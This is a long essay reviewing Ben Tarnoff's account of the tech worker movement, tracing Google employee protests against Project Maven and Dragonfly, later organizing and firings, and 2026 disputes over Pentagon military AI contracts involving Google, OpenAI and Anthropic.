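# Ben Tarnoff's "The Making of the Tech Worker Movement" and the Google Revolts Against Military AI

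## The essay and the Google protests over Maven and Dragonfly

*The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* is a long essay by the American writer Ben Tarnoff on how employees of US technology companies came to organize as workers. Logic Magazine published it in May 2020, according to Nedzhvetskaya (2021), who later interviewed Tarnoff about it. The essay's turning point is a 2018 campaign inside Google against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses machine learning to analyze drone footage. The campaign ended with Google giving up the work, and people still compare later disputes to it. In 2026, Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks, and close to 600 employees signed a letter of protest. Fortune (2026) compared that dispute to the events of 2018.

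Tarnoff told the interviewer Max Nelson that he had written two books of American history before taking a job in the tech industry around 2015. Two years later, according to Jacobin, he launched Logic with Moira Weigel, Christa Hartsock and Jim Fingal. The essay ends with lessons for organizers who want well-paid professionals as allies of the working class. Tarnoff writes as a socialist for other socialists, and he spends much of it arguing with Marxist theorists of class.

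Tarnoff uses "tech worker" for anyone who works for a technology company, from the engineers to the people who clean the offices, and sorts these workers into three groups:

- subcontracted service workers, such as janitors, cooks and security guards;
- subcontracted office workers, who moderate content, label data or write software while another firm employs them;
- full-time office workers on the company's own payroll, among whom software engineers are usually the best paid and most numerous.

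The middle group is larger than outsiders might expect. Tarnoff cites a March 2019 New York Times report that Google had 121,000 temps, vendors and contractors and 102,000 full-time employees. He also sorts the struggles by their goals. Some were over wages, benefits and working conditions, some were against sexism and racism at work, and others, including the Maven and Dragonfly protests, opposed the social harm that a particular product or contract might do.

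Tarnoff acknowledges that he leaves out gig workers and Amazon's warehouse workers, though he calls their protests central to the movement. He gives most of his space to full-time office workers because he finds their path to a worker identity the most interesting. In an endnote, he discloses that he has been involved since 2016 with the Tech Workers Coalition (TWC), which a union organizer and a software engineer started in 2014. His involvement matters because the essay portrays TWC very favorably, presenting it as having had the right analysis early and then been confirmed by events. His account of Maven relies heavily on an organizer of the campaign, but reporters covered Google almost weekly in 2018, so readers can check his account against theirs.

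### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. In March 2018, Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, on the technology site Gizmodo, gave the first public account of Google's part in the project. They wrote that the software was initially meant to detect and identify objects in drone video, in as many as 38 categories. The military could also use it to track individuals as they moved to and from different places. Google said the software only flagged images for a person to review. The military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017.

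Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, on terms that barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. The contract's value was disputed. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that it was worth "only" $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) then quoted an internal message by Aileen Black of Google's defense sales team. Black put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million for Google over the 18 months, and added that as the program grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year".

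The Intercept took the $250 million as revenue that Google expected for itself. Black's wording was less specific, since she was writing about the program's budget, and the same emails mention that Amazon's cloud division also had some Maven-related work. But the gap between $9 million and $15 million is real, and so is the link Black drew between Maven and the Pentagon's move to cloud computing. The contract at stake in that move was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, worth $10 billion over ten years. The emails also show that managers expected trouble. Fei-Fei Li, then the cloud division's chief scientist, warned colleagues that the Maven deal would be "red meat to the media". Black thought the news would get out anyway and wanted Google to announce it first, but Google never did.

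Some employees had known about Maven from the start. An organizer whom Tarnoff interviewed in 2018 under the pseudonym Kim said that dissent began in September 2017, and that by January at least a dozen teams had heard of the project. A group of employees from cloud, AI, communications and other teams raised objections with Greene and through official channels, but the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed them. So the group posted about Maven on the company's internal social network, and most of Google found out that way around the end of February 2018. Greene replied that the project's purposes were strictly non-offensive, and many employees argued with her in the comments.

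The people who wrote the post then helped draft an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. About a hundred people signed on the first night, and the letter had a thousand signatures within a day. At a company-wide meeting, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice employees had beyond the question period. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, answered that being able to ask such a question was itself a voice, and that few companies would allow it. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune feature based on interviews with 32 current and former employees, gives the same account of the exchange. By Kim's count, another five or six hundred people signed on the day of the meeting, and a thousand more the next day.

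The short letter, which the Guardian printed as *We work for Google* (2018), opens with the belief that "Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories asked Google to cancel Maven immediately and to adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology. Greene had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, since once the military had the technology it could easily use it for such tasks. They also warned of damage to Google's brand and to its ability to compete for talent, and argued that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon did not make the work any less risky for Google.

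The New York Times reported the letter in early April 2018, when it had more than 3,100 signatures. By June it had over 4,000, and Kowitt gives an eventual total of nearly 5,000. That is a lot of people to sign a complaint against their own employer, but it is at most about a twentieth of the workforce, based on Kowitt's 2019 figure of more than 100,000 employees at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google itself called the activists a small but vocal group.

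A Google spokesperson described the company's Maven work to Gizmodo as a pilot project that supplied open-source machine-learning tools for use on unclassified data, "for non-offensive uses only". Kim recalled that managers told employees it was a small one-off with nothing custom in it. They also said they were drafting ethical principles but could not pause the business in the meantime. Management held three two-hour meetings on Maven, one each for the American, European and Asian offices, all open to everyone in the company. Employees used these meetings to press their objections.

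Reports that spring contradicted parts of Google's defense. On April 12 the news site Defense One reported, citing Pentagon officials, that Maven was a pilot for further work with Google and part of the company's bid for JEDI. According to the internal timeline that The Intercept obtained, a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the software, and Google engineers worked with the military on details down to the user interface. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Google was merely passing on open-source tools. Kim called management's statements lies and thought that the loss of trust hurt leadership as much as anything the organizers did.

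Meanwhile, the organizers continued their campaign in small groups that mostly worked independently. They made sure that someone asked about Maven at every weekly all-hands meeting, kept a list of colleagues who had quit, handed out stickers and filled the company's internal meme site with jokes mocking the executives. A few employees refused to interview job candidates. In April TWC started a petition that workers at Amazon, IBM and Microsoft signed.

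Academics joined the protest in May, when Peter Asaro, Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman wrote the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons. They asked Google to end the contract, to commit not to develop military technologies or let the military use the personal data it held, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Their argument went further than the employees'. The United States was already carrying out "signature strikes", which target people based on probabilities drawn from long-range surveillance, and whose legality was disputed. They argued that more accurate image recognition would not solve this and might make it worse, because commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce or remove human review. The letter had more than 90 signatories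 on release, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and 1,179 by June 25. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page's graduate work at Stanford.

About a dozen employees resigned. The introduction to Tarnoff's interview puts the number at "dozens", but news reports of the time don't support that many. One of those who resigned was Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, who told Kowitt that her work would have enabled later stages of Maven. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* also lists concerns about diversity and Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference as factors in some of the resignations.

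On Friday, June 1, 2018, Greene told the cloud division that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's account, which Fortune ran as *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Gizmodo's sources, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), said Greene added that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now. The announcement astonished Kim, and some of the organizers had been losing heart before it came.

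Tarnoff sometimes writes that Google "canceled" the contract, which slightly overstates what the company did. The employees had asked for immediate cancellation, but Google let the contract run to its end in March 2019, as Kim complained at the time. Google also remained open to military customers. Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI when she spoke, and the AI Principles that Google published days later ruled out weapons but not all work for the armed forces. Pichai later denied that the protest had decided the outcome. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a New York Times conference that autumn, explaining that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. Greene's remark to her own staff is better evidence than Pichai's denial, since she had little reason to exaggerate how much the backlash had hurt.

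### Dragonfly

On August 1, 2018, The Intercept published Ryan Gallagher's *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal*, which reported that Google was building a search app for China, code-named Dragonfly, that would blacklist websites and search terms about human rights, democracy, religion and peaceful protest. Work had begun in the spring of 2017 and sped up after Pichai met a senior Chinese official that December. Most employees had not heard of the project before. Google had pulled its search engine out of China in 2010, after hackers attacked the company, and some employees saw that decision as proof that "Don't be evil" meant something. Others welcomed the idea of going back.

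A week later The Intercept (2018) explained how the blacklist worked. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory whose search box sent users' queries to Baidu, China's leading search engine. Dragonfly's engineers took sample queries from 265.com, looked at which websites Google would return, and checked whether China's national firewall blocked them. They compiled a list of thousands of banned sites, including Wikipedia and the BBC, and built it into a working prototype that removed links to those sites from its search results.

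Google responded to employees' anger by cutting off their access to documents about Dragonfly, according to AFP's *Googlers bristle at censoring search for China* (2018). By mid-August, staff had written an internal letter. In *Dear Google Employees* (2018), the writer Douglas Rushkoff congratulated them on the letter and on demanding the information they needed to know what they were building. This complaint differed from the one over Maven, as some people had worked on parts of Dragonfly without knowing what they were for. Pichai told the company on August 16 that the plan was exploratory and in its "early stages". Yet in late July managers had instructed the team to get the app into a "launch-ready state", according to an Intercept report that the blog Straight Line Logic reposted.

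A handful of people quit. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, believed he was the sixth or seventh to give Dragonfly as a reason. When the Senate Commerce Committee called Google's chief privacy officer to a hearing in September, Poulson sent the committee a letter. Gallagher (2018) recounts in *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China* that by October the critics included human rights groups, senators and Vice President Mike Pence, who told Google to end the project at once. In November, Tarnoff writes, hundreds of Google employees signed an open letter demanding that the company halt work on Dragonfly. That was far fewer than had signed against Maven. In December, Pichai told the House Judiciary Committee that "right now" Google had no plans to launch a search engine in China, but he would not rule out launching one later.

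By then the project was already in serious difficulty because of an internal dispute over data that had little to do with petitions. The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (December 17, 2018) reports that Google's rules required its privacy staff to review any analysis of people's search queries, but nobody had told them about the data from 265.com. They learned of it from The Intercept in August and confronted the executives in charge. After several discussions, the company barred the Dragonfly engineers from using the data. The engineers had to use Chinese-language searches from places like the United States and Malaysia instead, which differ so much from searches inside China that the team could hardly refine its results. Managers moved several groups of engineers to projects for India, Brazil and other markets. Kowitt writes that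 by the end of the year everyone on Dragonfly had heard that they were being reassigned. In 2019 Google said it had no plans to launch search in China and was not working on such a project.

Search Engine Land's *Google's Chinese search project 'Dragonfly' ends (for now)* attributed the project's end to both internal and external pressure. Gallagher's anonymous sources gave two explanations: that losing the data had stopped progress, and that the leaks and the outcry inside and outside Google had forced executives to shelve the plan, at least for a time. Google did not respond to The Intercept's questions. The two explanations are compatible, since the privacy dispute stopped the engineering and the publicity, with Congress now asking questions, made it harder to start again. There is no sign that the November letter was decisive, and it came more than two months after the fight over the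 data began. Employees did a great deal to end Dragonfly, but the ones who can be shown to have mattered most are those who talked to a reporter and the privacy staff who insisted on a review that company rules already required. Maven is a much clearer case of a successful mass protest.

### Other companies, and the walkout

Well before Dragonfly came to light, employees at other companies had copied the form of the Maven letter. Two and a half weeks after Greene's announcement, Microsoft employees posted an open letter on the company's internal message board against a $19.4 million cloud contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations. Two days later, news broke of a letter inside Amazon asking the company to cut its ties with ICE and stop selling facial recognition to police departments and government agencies. Within the week, news also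 broke of a letter at Salesforce, a maker of business software, over its contract with Customs and Border Protection, which more than 650 people signed. The campaigns shared a hashtag, #TechWontBuildIt. They did not soon get the same result as the Maven letter, and Tarnoff reports no canceled contract at any of the three companies.

The year's largest protest was over Google's handling of sexual misconduct rather than a product. In late October 2018, the New York Times reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, a $90 million exit package despite an accusation of sexual misconduct that the company had found credible. Rubin said the story contained numerous inaccuracies. A week later, on November 1, about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out of Google offices in 50 cities, starting in Tokyo at 11:10 a.m. Many of the organizers had also worked on the campaigns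 against Maven and Dragonfly. They described themselves as part of a movement with teachers and fast food workers, and they included contractors in their demands.

Pichai sent a memo of support before the walkout, and the chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, walked out with her own team, which some organizers resented as an attempt to turn a protest into a company event. The organizers' demands included an end to pay inequity, a public report on sexual harassment, and a seat for an employee representative on the board. They also wanted Google to stop forcing employees to take harassment and discrimination claims to private arbitration instead of court. Google agreed to this, first for sexual harassment and assault claims and then, in February 2019, for all employee disputes. By Kowitt's count, that was the only demand it met.

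## Why well-paid engineers came to call themselves workers

During the 2018 walkout, Google employees chanted that "women's rights are worker's rights." In San Francisco they met at Harry Bridges Plaza, named for a leader of the city's 1934 waterfront strike, and the organizer Amr Gaber spoke about that strike. Well-paid American engineers had rarely talked like this, and Tarnoff tries to explain why they started. He thinks their jobs always had something in common with a janitor's, and that events after 2016 made them notice it.

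### What engineers share with owners and with workers

Marx expected capitalist societies to divide increasingly into a bourgeoisie that owns the businesses and a proletariat that works for them. Instead, clerical, technical and professional jobs multiplied in between, and Marxists have argued about them ever since. Tarnoff takes his answer from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who held that people in such jobs occupy a "contradictory class location", meaning that their work has some features of each class, so they can side with either.

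A software engineer at a company like Google resembles the owners mainly in having autonomy at work and, often, a meaningful amount of stock. Of the things engineers share with other workers, Tarnoff gives most weight to having no say in what the company invests in or builds. Their jobs are also less secure than they look. After the financial crisis, Google cut many of its full-time recruiting jobs and later brought them back as temporary ones, and Tarnoff thinks the same could happen to engineering jobs. In his interview with the sociologist Nedzhvetskaya (2021), he pointed out that US employers can fire almost any non-union employee at any time. A unionized cafeteria worker at Google can therefore contest a dismissal more easily than an engineer can.

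This list omits power over other workers. In 1977 Barbara and John Ehrenreich, who coined the term "professional-managerial class", argued that this class is objectively at odds with the working class because its function is to manage working-class life. Tarnoff addresses this only in an endnote, where he concedes that it is often true of tech and gives the example of an Uber engineer who writes the software that disciplines drivers. He also told Nedzhvetskaya that many Google employees directly supervise a few others, and that federal rules would probably keep many of them out of a conventional union for that reason.

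Tarnoff could fairly reply that a contradictory location is supposed to include features like this, but they make the alliance he wants harder than the essay suggests. An engineer and a janitor can both gain more say at work without either losing anything, whereas the Uber driver might be better off if the engineer's software didn't work.

### How people decide which class they belong to

If both descriptions of an engineer are true, Tarnoff thinks political struggle decides which one engineers adopt. He follows the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who thought that people have to fight over which class they belong to before classes can fight each other. Wright had similarly argued in 1976 that economics leaves open which class people in contradictory locations belong to, and that politics and ideology settle it.

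Tarnoff thinks Wright went too far. Tarnoff treats "I am a worker" as a hypothesis that people check against their working lives. A janitor finds plenty of evidence for it, and a subcontracted customer support representative with low pay and few benefits mostly does too. An engineer finds evidence both for and against it, so organizers have to draw attention to the evidence for it.

This correction is sensible, since without it organizers could in principle persuade anybody of anything. But it rules out very little for engineers. Tarnoff writes that class formation can succeed as long as a job has some proletarian elements, and nearly every job has some. A more useful prediction is that engineers should accept the worker identity more readily as their jobs get worse.

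Their jobs did get worse. US technology companies laid off more than 500,000 people between 2022 and 2024, according to the University of Washington (2025). In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), the organizer Clarissa Redwine recalls that many conversations in the late 2010s were about convincing tech employees that they were workers. She says this is "more or less no longer an issue" and thinks the problem now is whether people will take the risk of organizing. This is her impression rather than a survey finding, but it is the change Tarnoff's theory would predict.

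Organizers usually have to displace engineers' identity as professionals. In *Lessons from the Long Sixties for Organizing in Tech*, Andrews and Upadhya describe how schools, employers and professional associations taught American engineers in the 1970s to solve problems individually. The National Society of Professional Engineers was the largest institutional opponent of engineers' unions in that period.

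### Union drives, Trump and Maven

The lowest-paid people in the industry organized first. In 1992, after campaigning for a year and a half, including a hunger strike outside Apple's offices, more than 130 janitors at an Apple subcontractor signed their first union contract. From 2014 to 2017, 5,000 subcontracted service workers in Silicon Valley unionized. A 2016 study put their average pay at roughly $20,000 a year, which would not have covered a year's rent on a typical home in Santa Clara County.

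TWC brought full-time employees into these drives. In November 2016 it announced that it would help security guards organize with the Service Employees International Union, and in early 2017 it began helping cafeteria workers organize with another union, UNITE HERE. At Facebook, full-time employees handed out union materials, signed union organizers into the campus as guests and joined visits to workers' homes. More than 500 food service workers there voted to unionize in July 2017. One of the Facebook employees told Tarnoff that they had read Silicon Valley writers who railed against unions, but changed their mind after talking to cafeteria workers about what better wages would mean to them. The employee also learned practical skills, such as finding leverage and measuring a campaign's coverage of a workplace.

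Andrews and Upadhya also think service workers arguably set off class consciousness among their better-paid colleagues. It is unclear how many engineers this reached, because Tarnoff gives no number for the full-time employees who joined the drives, and the people he quotes on the drives' effect later did organizing of their own.

Donald Trump's election affected far more of them. Most full-time tech employees and many of their executives had opposed Trump. On December 14, 2016, the heads of Apple, Amazon and Alphabet, along with Facebook's chief operating officer, met the president-elect at Trump Tower for what became known as the Tech Summit. Trump had promised a registry of Muslims and more deportations, and employees feared that their companies would supply the software. The day before the summit, tech employees published the Never Again pledge, promising not to build databases identifying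 people by race, religion or national origin. The title refers to the punch-card machines that IBM provided to the Nazis. The pledge drew 1,300 signatures in 48 hours and nearly 3,000 in the eight days before the organizers closed it.

The pledge listed options ranging from destroying data sets to resigning, but the signatories had no agreed plan for keeping their promise. TWC had a more definite approach. It held that the industry consisted of workers and bosses, and that the workers could press demands together. Its meetings grew, and in January 2017 about 70 people joined its protest outside Palantir, a data company whose software helped ICE with deportations. Later that month more than 2,000 Google employees walked out over Trump's ban on entry from seven Muslim-majority countries, but Pichai and Brin spoke at the event and the employees made no demands of the company.

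Critics on the right, and some on the left, have asked why these employees were silent under Obama. Tarnoff concedes many of the facts behind this criticism. Palantir began building a records system for ICE in 2014, and the Pentagon's push into machine learning also started under Obama. He replied to Nedzhvetskaya that employees had always discussed the harms of their products, and that in 2011 Google staff had pushed management to drop a rule requiring real names on its social network. One campaign about user names is weak evidence, and Tarnoff himself writes that the movement is hard to imagine without Trump's victory.

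Later events better support Tarnoff's argument. If tech employees were simply partisans, Trump's return in January 2025 should have set off another wave of protest at once. But by Redwine's account in Jacobin, organizing was near its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, because the job market had turned against employees and organizing had become riskier. Her co-author JS Tan adds that many employers moved toward Trump because of unrest among their employees. LPE Project's *Tech's Turn to Trump Was a Labor Story* also attributes the industry's move to the right partly to worker organizing.

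The Maven campaign then brought Google's employees into direct conflict with management. An organizer told Tarnoff that many of them had never considered that their values might differ from the leadership's. They learned that however good their jobs were, they were "still workers, not owners".

### Professional ethics and the culture war

Much of what these employees wrote doesn't mention class. The Maven letter was about war and Google's brand. Google employees (2018) wrote in their letter against Dragonfly that many of them had taken their jobs "with the company's values in mind". Tarnoff admits that many well-paid participants prefer to speak of professional ethics or corporate responsibility. Some journalists described the disputes as a culture war between "woke" staff and their executives.

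Tarnoff told Nedzhvetskaya that people do have different values, but that those values can't be understood apart from their experience of class. Employees made demands that executives concerned with profit couldn't meet, and the refusals made it clear who held power. This explains how someone could begin with a moral objection and end up with a view about class. It doesn't show that the objection itself came from class, or that most signatories ever changed their view. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for the move from moral objection to class, citing research suggesting that taking part in social and ethical activism strongly predicts taking part in labor organizing, though this may be because some people are inclined to do both.

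The wording of the April 2026 letter against classified military work fits poorly with Tarnoff's account. The signatories wrote as "people working on AI" whose "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses, as quoted in TechRadar's *‘Human lives are already being lost’*. They also warned of damage to Google's reputation and business. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed.

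Yet the signatories also objected that harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (Quartz, *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai*, 2026). Tarnoff counts this lack of say as the engineer's main resemblance to a worker, though the signatories did not draw his conclusion. If vice presidents have the same complaint, having no say over contracts is a poor way to tell workers from bosses.

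Google employees do use the language of labor when they talk about their own jobs. The Alphabet Workers Union, a members-only union that admits contractors as well as full-time staff, started a petition for layoff protections whose signatories call themselves "the undersigned Google workers". It has more than 4,500 signatures, according to NDTV's *Amid Google's AI Push, 4,500 Employees Write To Sundar Pichai Over Layoffs*. On this evidence, employees have adopted the worker identity more over job security than over what Google builds.

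### Race and gender

Most of the movement's leaders were women and people of color, which Tarnoff connects to their treatment at work. They earned less on average than other full-time office workers and faced more discrimination, so the worker identity fitted their experience more closely. Stephanie Parker, one of the walkout's organizers, told Wired that watching cafeteria workers and guards make demands helped her see parallels with her own experience as a Black woman in tech. A 2016 report estimated that Black and Latinx people made up 10 percent of Silicon Valley's direct workforce but 58 percent of its blue-collar contract workforce. An organizer told Tarnoff that many supporters of the Maven campaign came from parts of the world where the US military had been extremely destructive.

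This plausibly explains who led, but Tarnoff supports it mainly with individual testimony, and Sum and colleagues can't test it because they collected no data on race or gender. The same disadvantages can also keep people quiet. Sum and colleagues' interviewees said workers on H-1B visas, which tie an immigrant to an employer, had to be careful about publicly supporting a union because they feared deportation. Race also divided the organizers at Google. Gaber, who had spoken at Harry Bridges Plaza, refused to join the Alphabet Workers Union and said its founders had excluded experienced organizers of color.

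### Leadership by the lowest-paid

Tarnoff writes that "the militancy of a software engineer is a fragile thing," since engineers still have reasons to side with the owners. He concludes that engineers should join coalitions controlled by people with fewer such reasons, such as Google security guards, Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse workers.

Andrews and Upadhya recount that European Marxists had a similar argument after the strikes of 1968. Serge Mallet, who studied the French strikes, thought skilled technicians could lead other workers because they were hard to replace and wanted control over the technology they worked with. In Italy, Sergio Bologna thought technicians' militancy depended on that of other workers. At Borletti, an Italian appliance maker, a white-collar strike failed in the winter of 1968 because the blue-collar workers didn't support it. White-collar militants then tried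 to make amends for having opposed blue-collar protests.

Sum and colleagues found some of the fragility that Tarnoff describes, with companies using stock options and buyouts to get higher-paid workers to opt out of organizing. But Tarnoff's main example, the Maven campaign, is a poor example of leadership from below, because full-time employees led it and he does not report that guards or cleaners took part. His closest example is a one-day strike in July 2019 at an Amazon warehouse in Minnesota, which a group of office workers traveled from Seattle to support.

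The two groups may also want different things. The more precarious organizers in the study by Sum and colleagues mostly put pay and job security first, so a movement under their control might spend less time on military contracts, though it wouldn't necessarily ignore them. One data worker was horrified to realize that the data they had labeled may have helped train AI weapons, and complained that "nobody asked me".

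Even the name "tech worker" may put off people outside technical jobs. TWC deliberately uses it broadly, and a member quoted in Commune's *Technology and Worker Power* thought the industry had become too big for it to mean just a well-paid programmer. But a member of TWC's Berlin and Italian groups argues in *The “Tech Worker” and its limits* that the identity is great for mobilizing technical staff but mostly fails to interest anyone else. A logistics worker who spoke to Sum and colleagues welcomed support from office staff but didn't identify as a tech worker.

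### How much the organizers' accounts can show

The most detailed later evidence on Tarnoff's argument comes from Sum and colleagues, who interviewed 44 organizers from 28 US workplaces for about 90 minutes each. Many described jobs that were worse than outsiders assume. A customer support worker said many people in support, contract and logistics jobs made $30,000 a year, and a contractor reported earning a third as much as a colleague doing the same work. Many organizers wanted more say in company decisions and saw their ethical objections as part of the same struggle. Several said organizing had changed how they understood their position, as Tarnoff would expect.

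However, the researchers recruited people through social media, TWC's Slack channel and flyers at an organizing conference, and people from TWC's circles could be expected to agree with its analysis. The researchers interviewed no cleaners or cafeteria staff, and three of the four had been heavily involved in union campaigns. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022) is based on 29 interviews, all with people who had organized collective action, and Tarnoff also relied heavily on organizers. Such accounts can show how some employees came to see themselves as workers, but not how many did or why most of their colleagues didn't.

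Tarnoff restated his argument with Petcoff in early 2021, in *Tech Workers at Every Level Can Organize to Build Power*. He has since worked on other subjects, and his latest book, written with Quinn Slobodian, is about Elon Musk (The Dig, *Muskism w/ Ben Tarnoff & Quinn Slobodian*, 2026).

In 2023 researchers at the University of Washington recruited 29 tech workers who had lost their jobs, whether or not they had ever organized. The group was ambivalent about tech work and often found it unfulfilling, but planned to stay in the industry. On Tarnoff's theory, a layoff should be strong evidence to engineers that they are workers. One organizer told Sum and colleagues that it often doesn't have that effect because the industry's culture leads people to see a layoff as a personal failure and respond by trying to prove their worth through hard work.

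## How employees can move a company without a strike

Google's employees won the Maven dispute while nearly all of them kept working. Tarnoff attributes this to the labor market. Software engineers are expensive to hire and train and can usually find another job easily, so managers at the big technology companies fear bad morale. Unhappy engineers may leave or lose interest in their work, and the company may find it harder to recruit new ones. Employees can threaten profits just by showing that they are unhappy. Tarnoff thinks even the November 2018 walkout worked this way, as it was too short to cost Google much and mainly registered discontent.

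One unhappy engineer isn't much of a threat, so employees have to organize. That was unusually easy at Google. The company had thousands of internal mailing lists, its own social network and a meme site, and it let people use them to argue openly with executives. Someone with a complaint could reach most of their colleagues without asking permission.

Tarnoff says less about what a company loses by giving in to its employees. Management will give in only if that loss is smaller than the loss of staff. Maven met this condition easily, because the contract was small and the Pentagon didn't punish Google for leaving. Google arguably gave up more that October, when it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI and cited its new AI Principles. But it also said it lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it may not have had much chance of winning. The threat to quit also depends on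 engineers having somewhere better to work, and on organizers keeping their own jobs long enough to organize.

### Firings at Google, and two disputes over Israel

The method kept working for a while. In spring 2019 Google shortened the contracts of 34 temps who had helped write the "personality" of Google Assistant, and more than 900 employees signed a protest letter. Google then promised to require the firms that supply its US contract staff to pay at least $15 an hour and offer health insurance and 12 weeks of parental leave.

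By then, some organizers were already in trouble. Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, who had helped lead the walkout, complained in an internal letter in April 2019 that managers were retaliating against them, and both had left by the end of July. Google fired four employees involved in organizing that November, saying they had broken its data-security rules, and a fifth in December. Executives also restricted access to internal information and cut back the meetings where employees could question them. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Laura Nolan, the engineer who had resigned over Maven, told the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) that Google had also shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists, and that this made organizing harder.

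This is good evidence for one part of Tarnoff's account, since Google had little reason to close forums that did it no harm. But the firings exposed a weakness in the method, because replacing five engineers costs a company of Google's size almost nothing and firing them warns everyone else.

Project Nimbus was a much harder contract to drop than Maven. Under this $1.2 billion deal, signed in 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract forbids either company to shut off its services or deny them to particular government bodies. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at Google offices in New York and California. Google kept the contract and fired 28 people the next day and others soon afterwards, about 50 in total according to the organizers.

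By 2025, even discussing Nimbus at work was hard. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, told Breese that a senior manager turned down her request to talk about it in a team meeting. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels, and says the company deleted any that contained the word "genocide" for breaking a rule against aggressive language.

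Microsoft's employees got further. They campaigned against the company's Israeli military contracts for more than a year and held a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of them. In August 2025 the Guardian and two local publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The next month Microsoft stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Smith said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

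As with Dragonfly, reporters had revealed something that broke the company's existing rules. The protests probably made the report harder to ignore, though it is hard to say by how much. Microsoft also kept other work for the Israeli military, so it conceded fairly little.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In 2026 the Pentagon made the consequences of refusal much more severe. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) bases its chronology on a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already worked with the Pentagon, but its terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to drop those limits,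 and Anthropic refused on February 26.

On March 3 Hegseth formally found that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Contractors could not use them in their work for the Pentagon either.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on September 25 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain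 risk*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

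Anthropic's refusal came from its management rather than from employee pressure, but employees at other companies rallied around it. As the February deadline approached, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own companies to refuse the same terms. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that another would give in first.

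OpenAI gave in and made a deal on the day of the deadline, though it had said publicly that it shared Anthropic's limits. In response, employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic," and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI then added language against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Protest could still get better terms, but OpenAI's employees had support from customers, which Google's employees mostly lacked.

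### Google's classified deal

In late April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified AI work. Almost immediately, news broke that Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to follow it.

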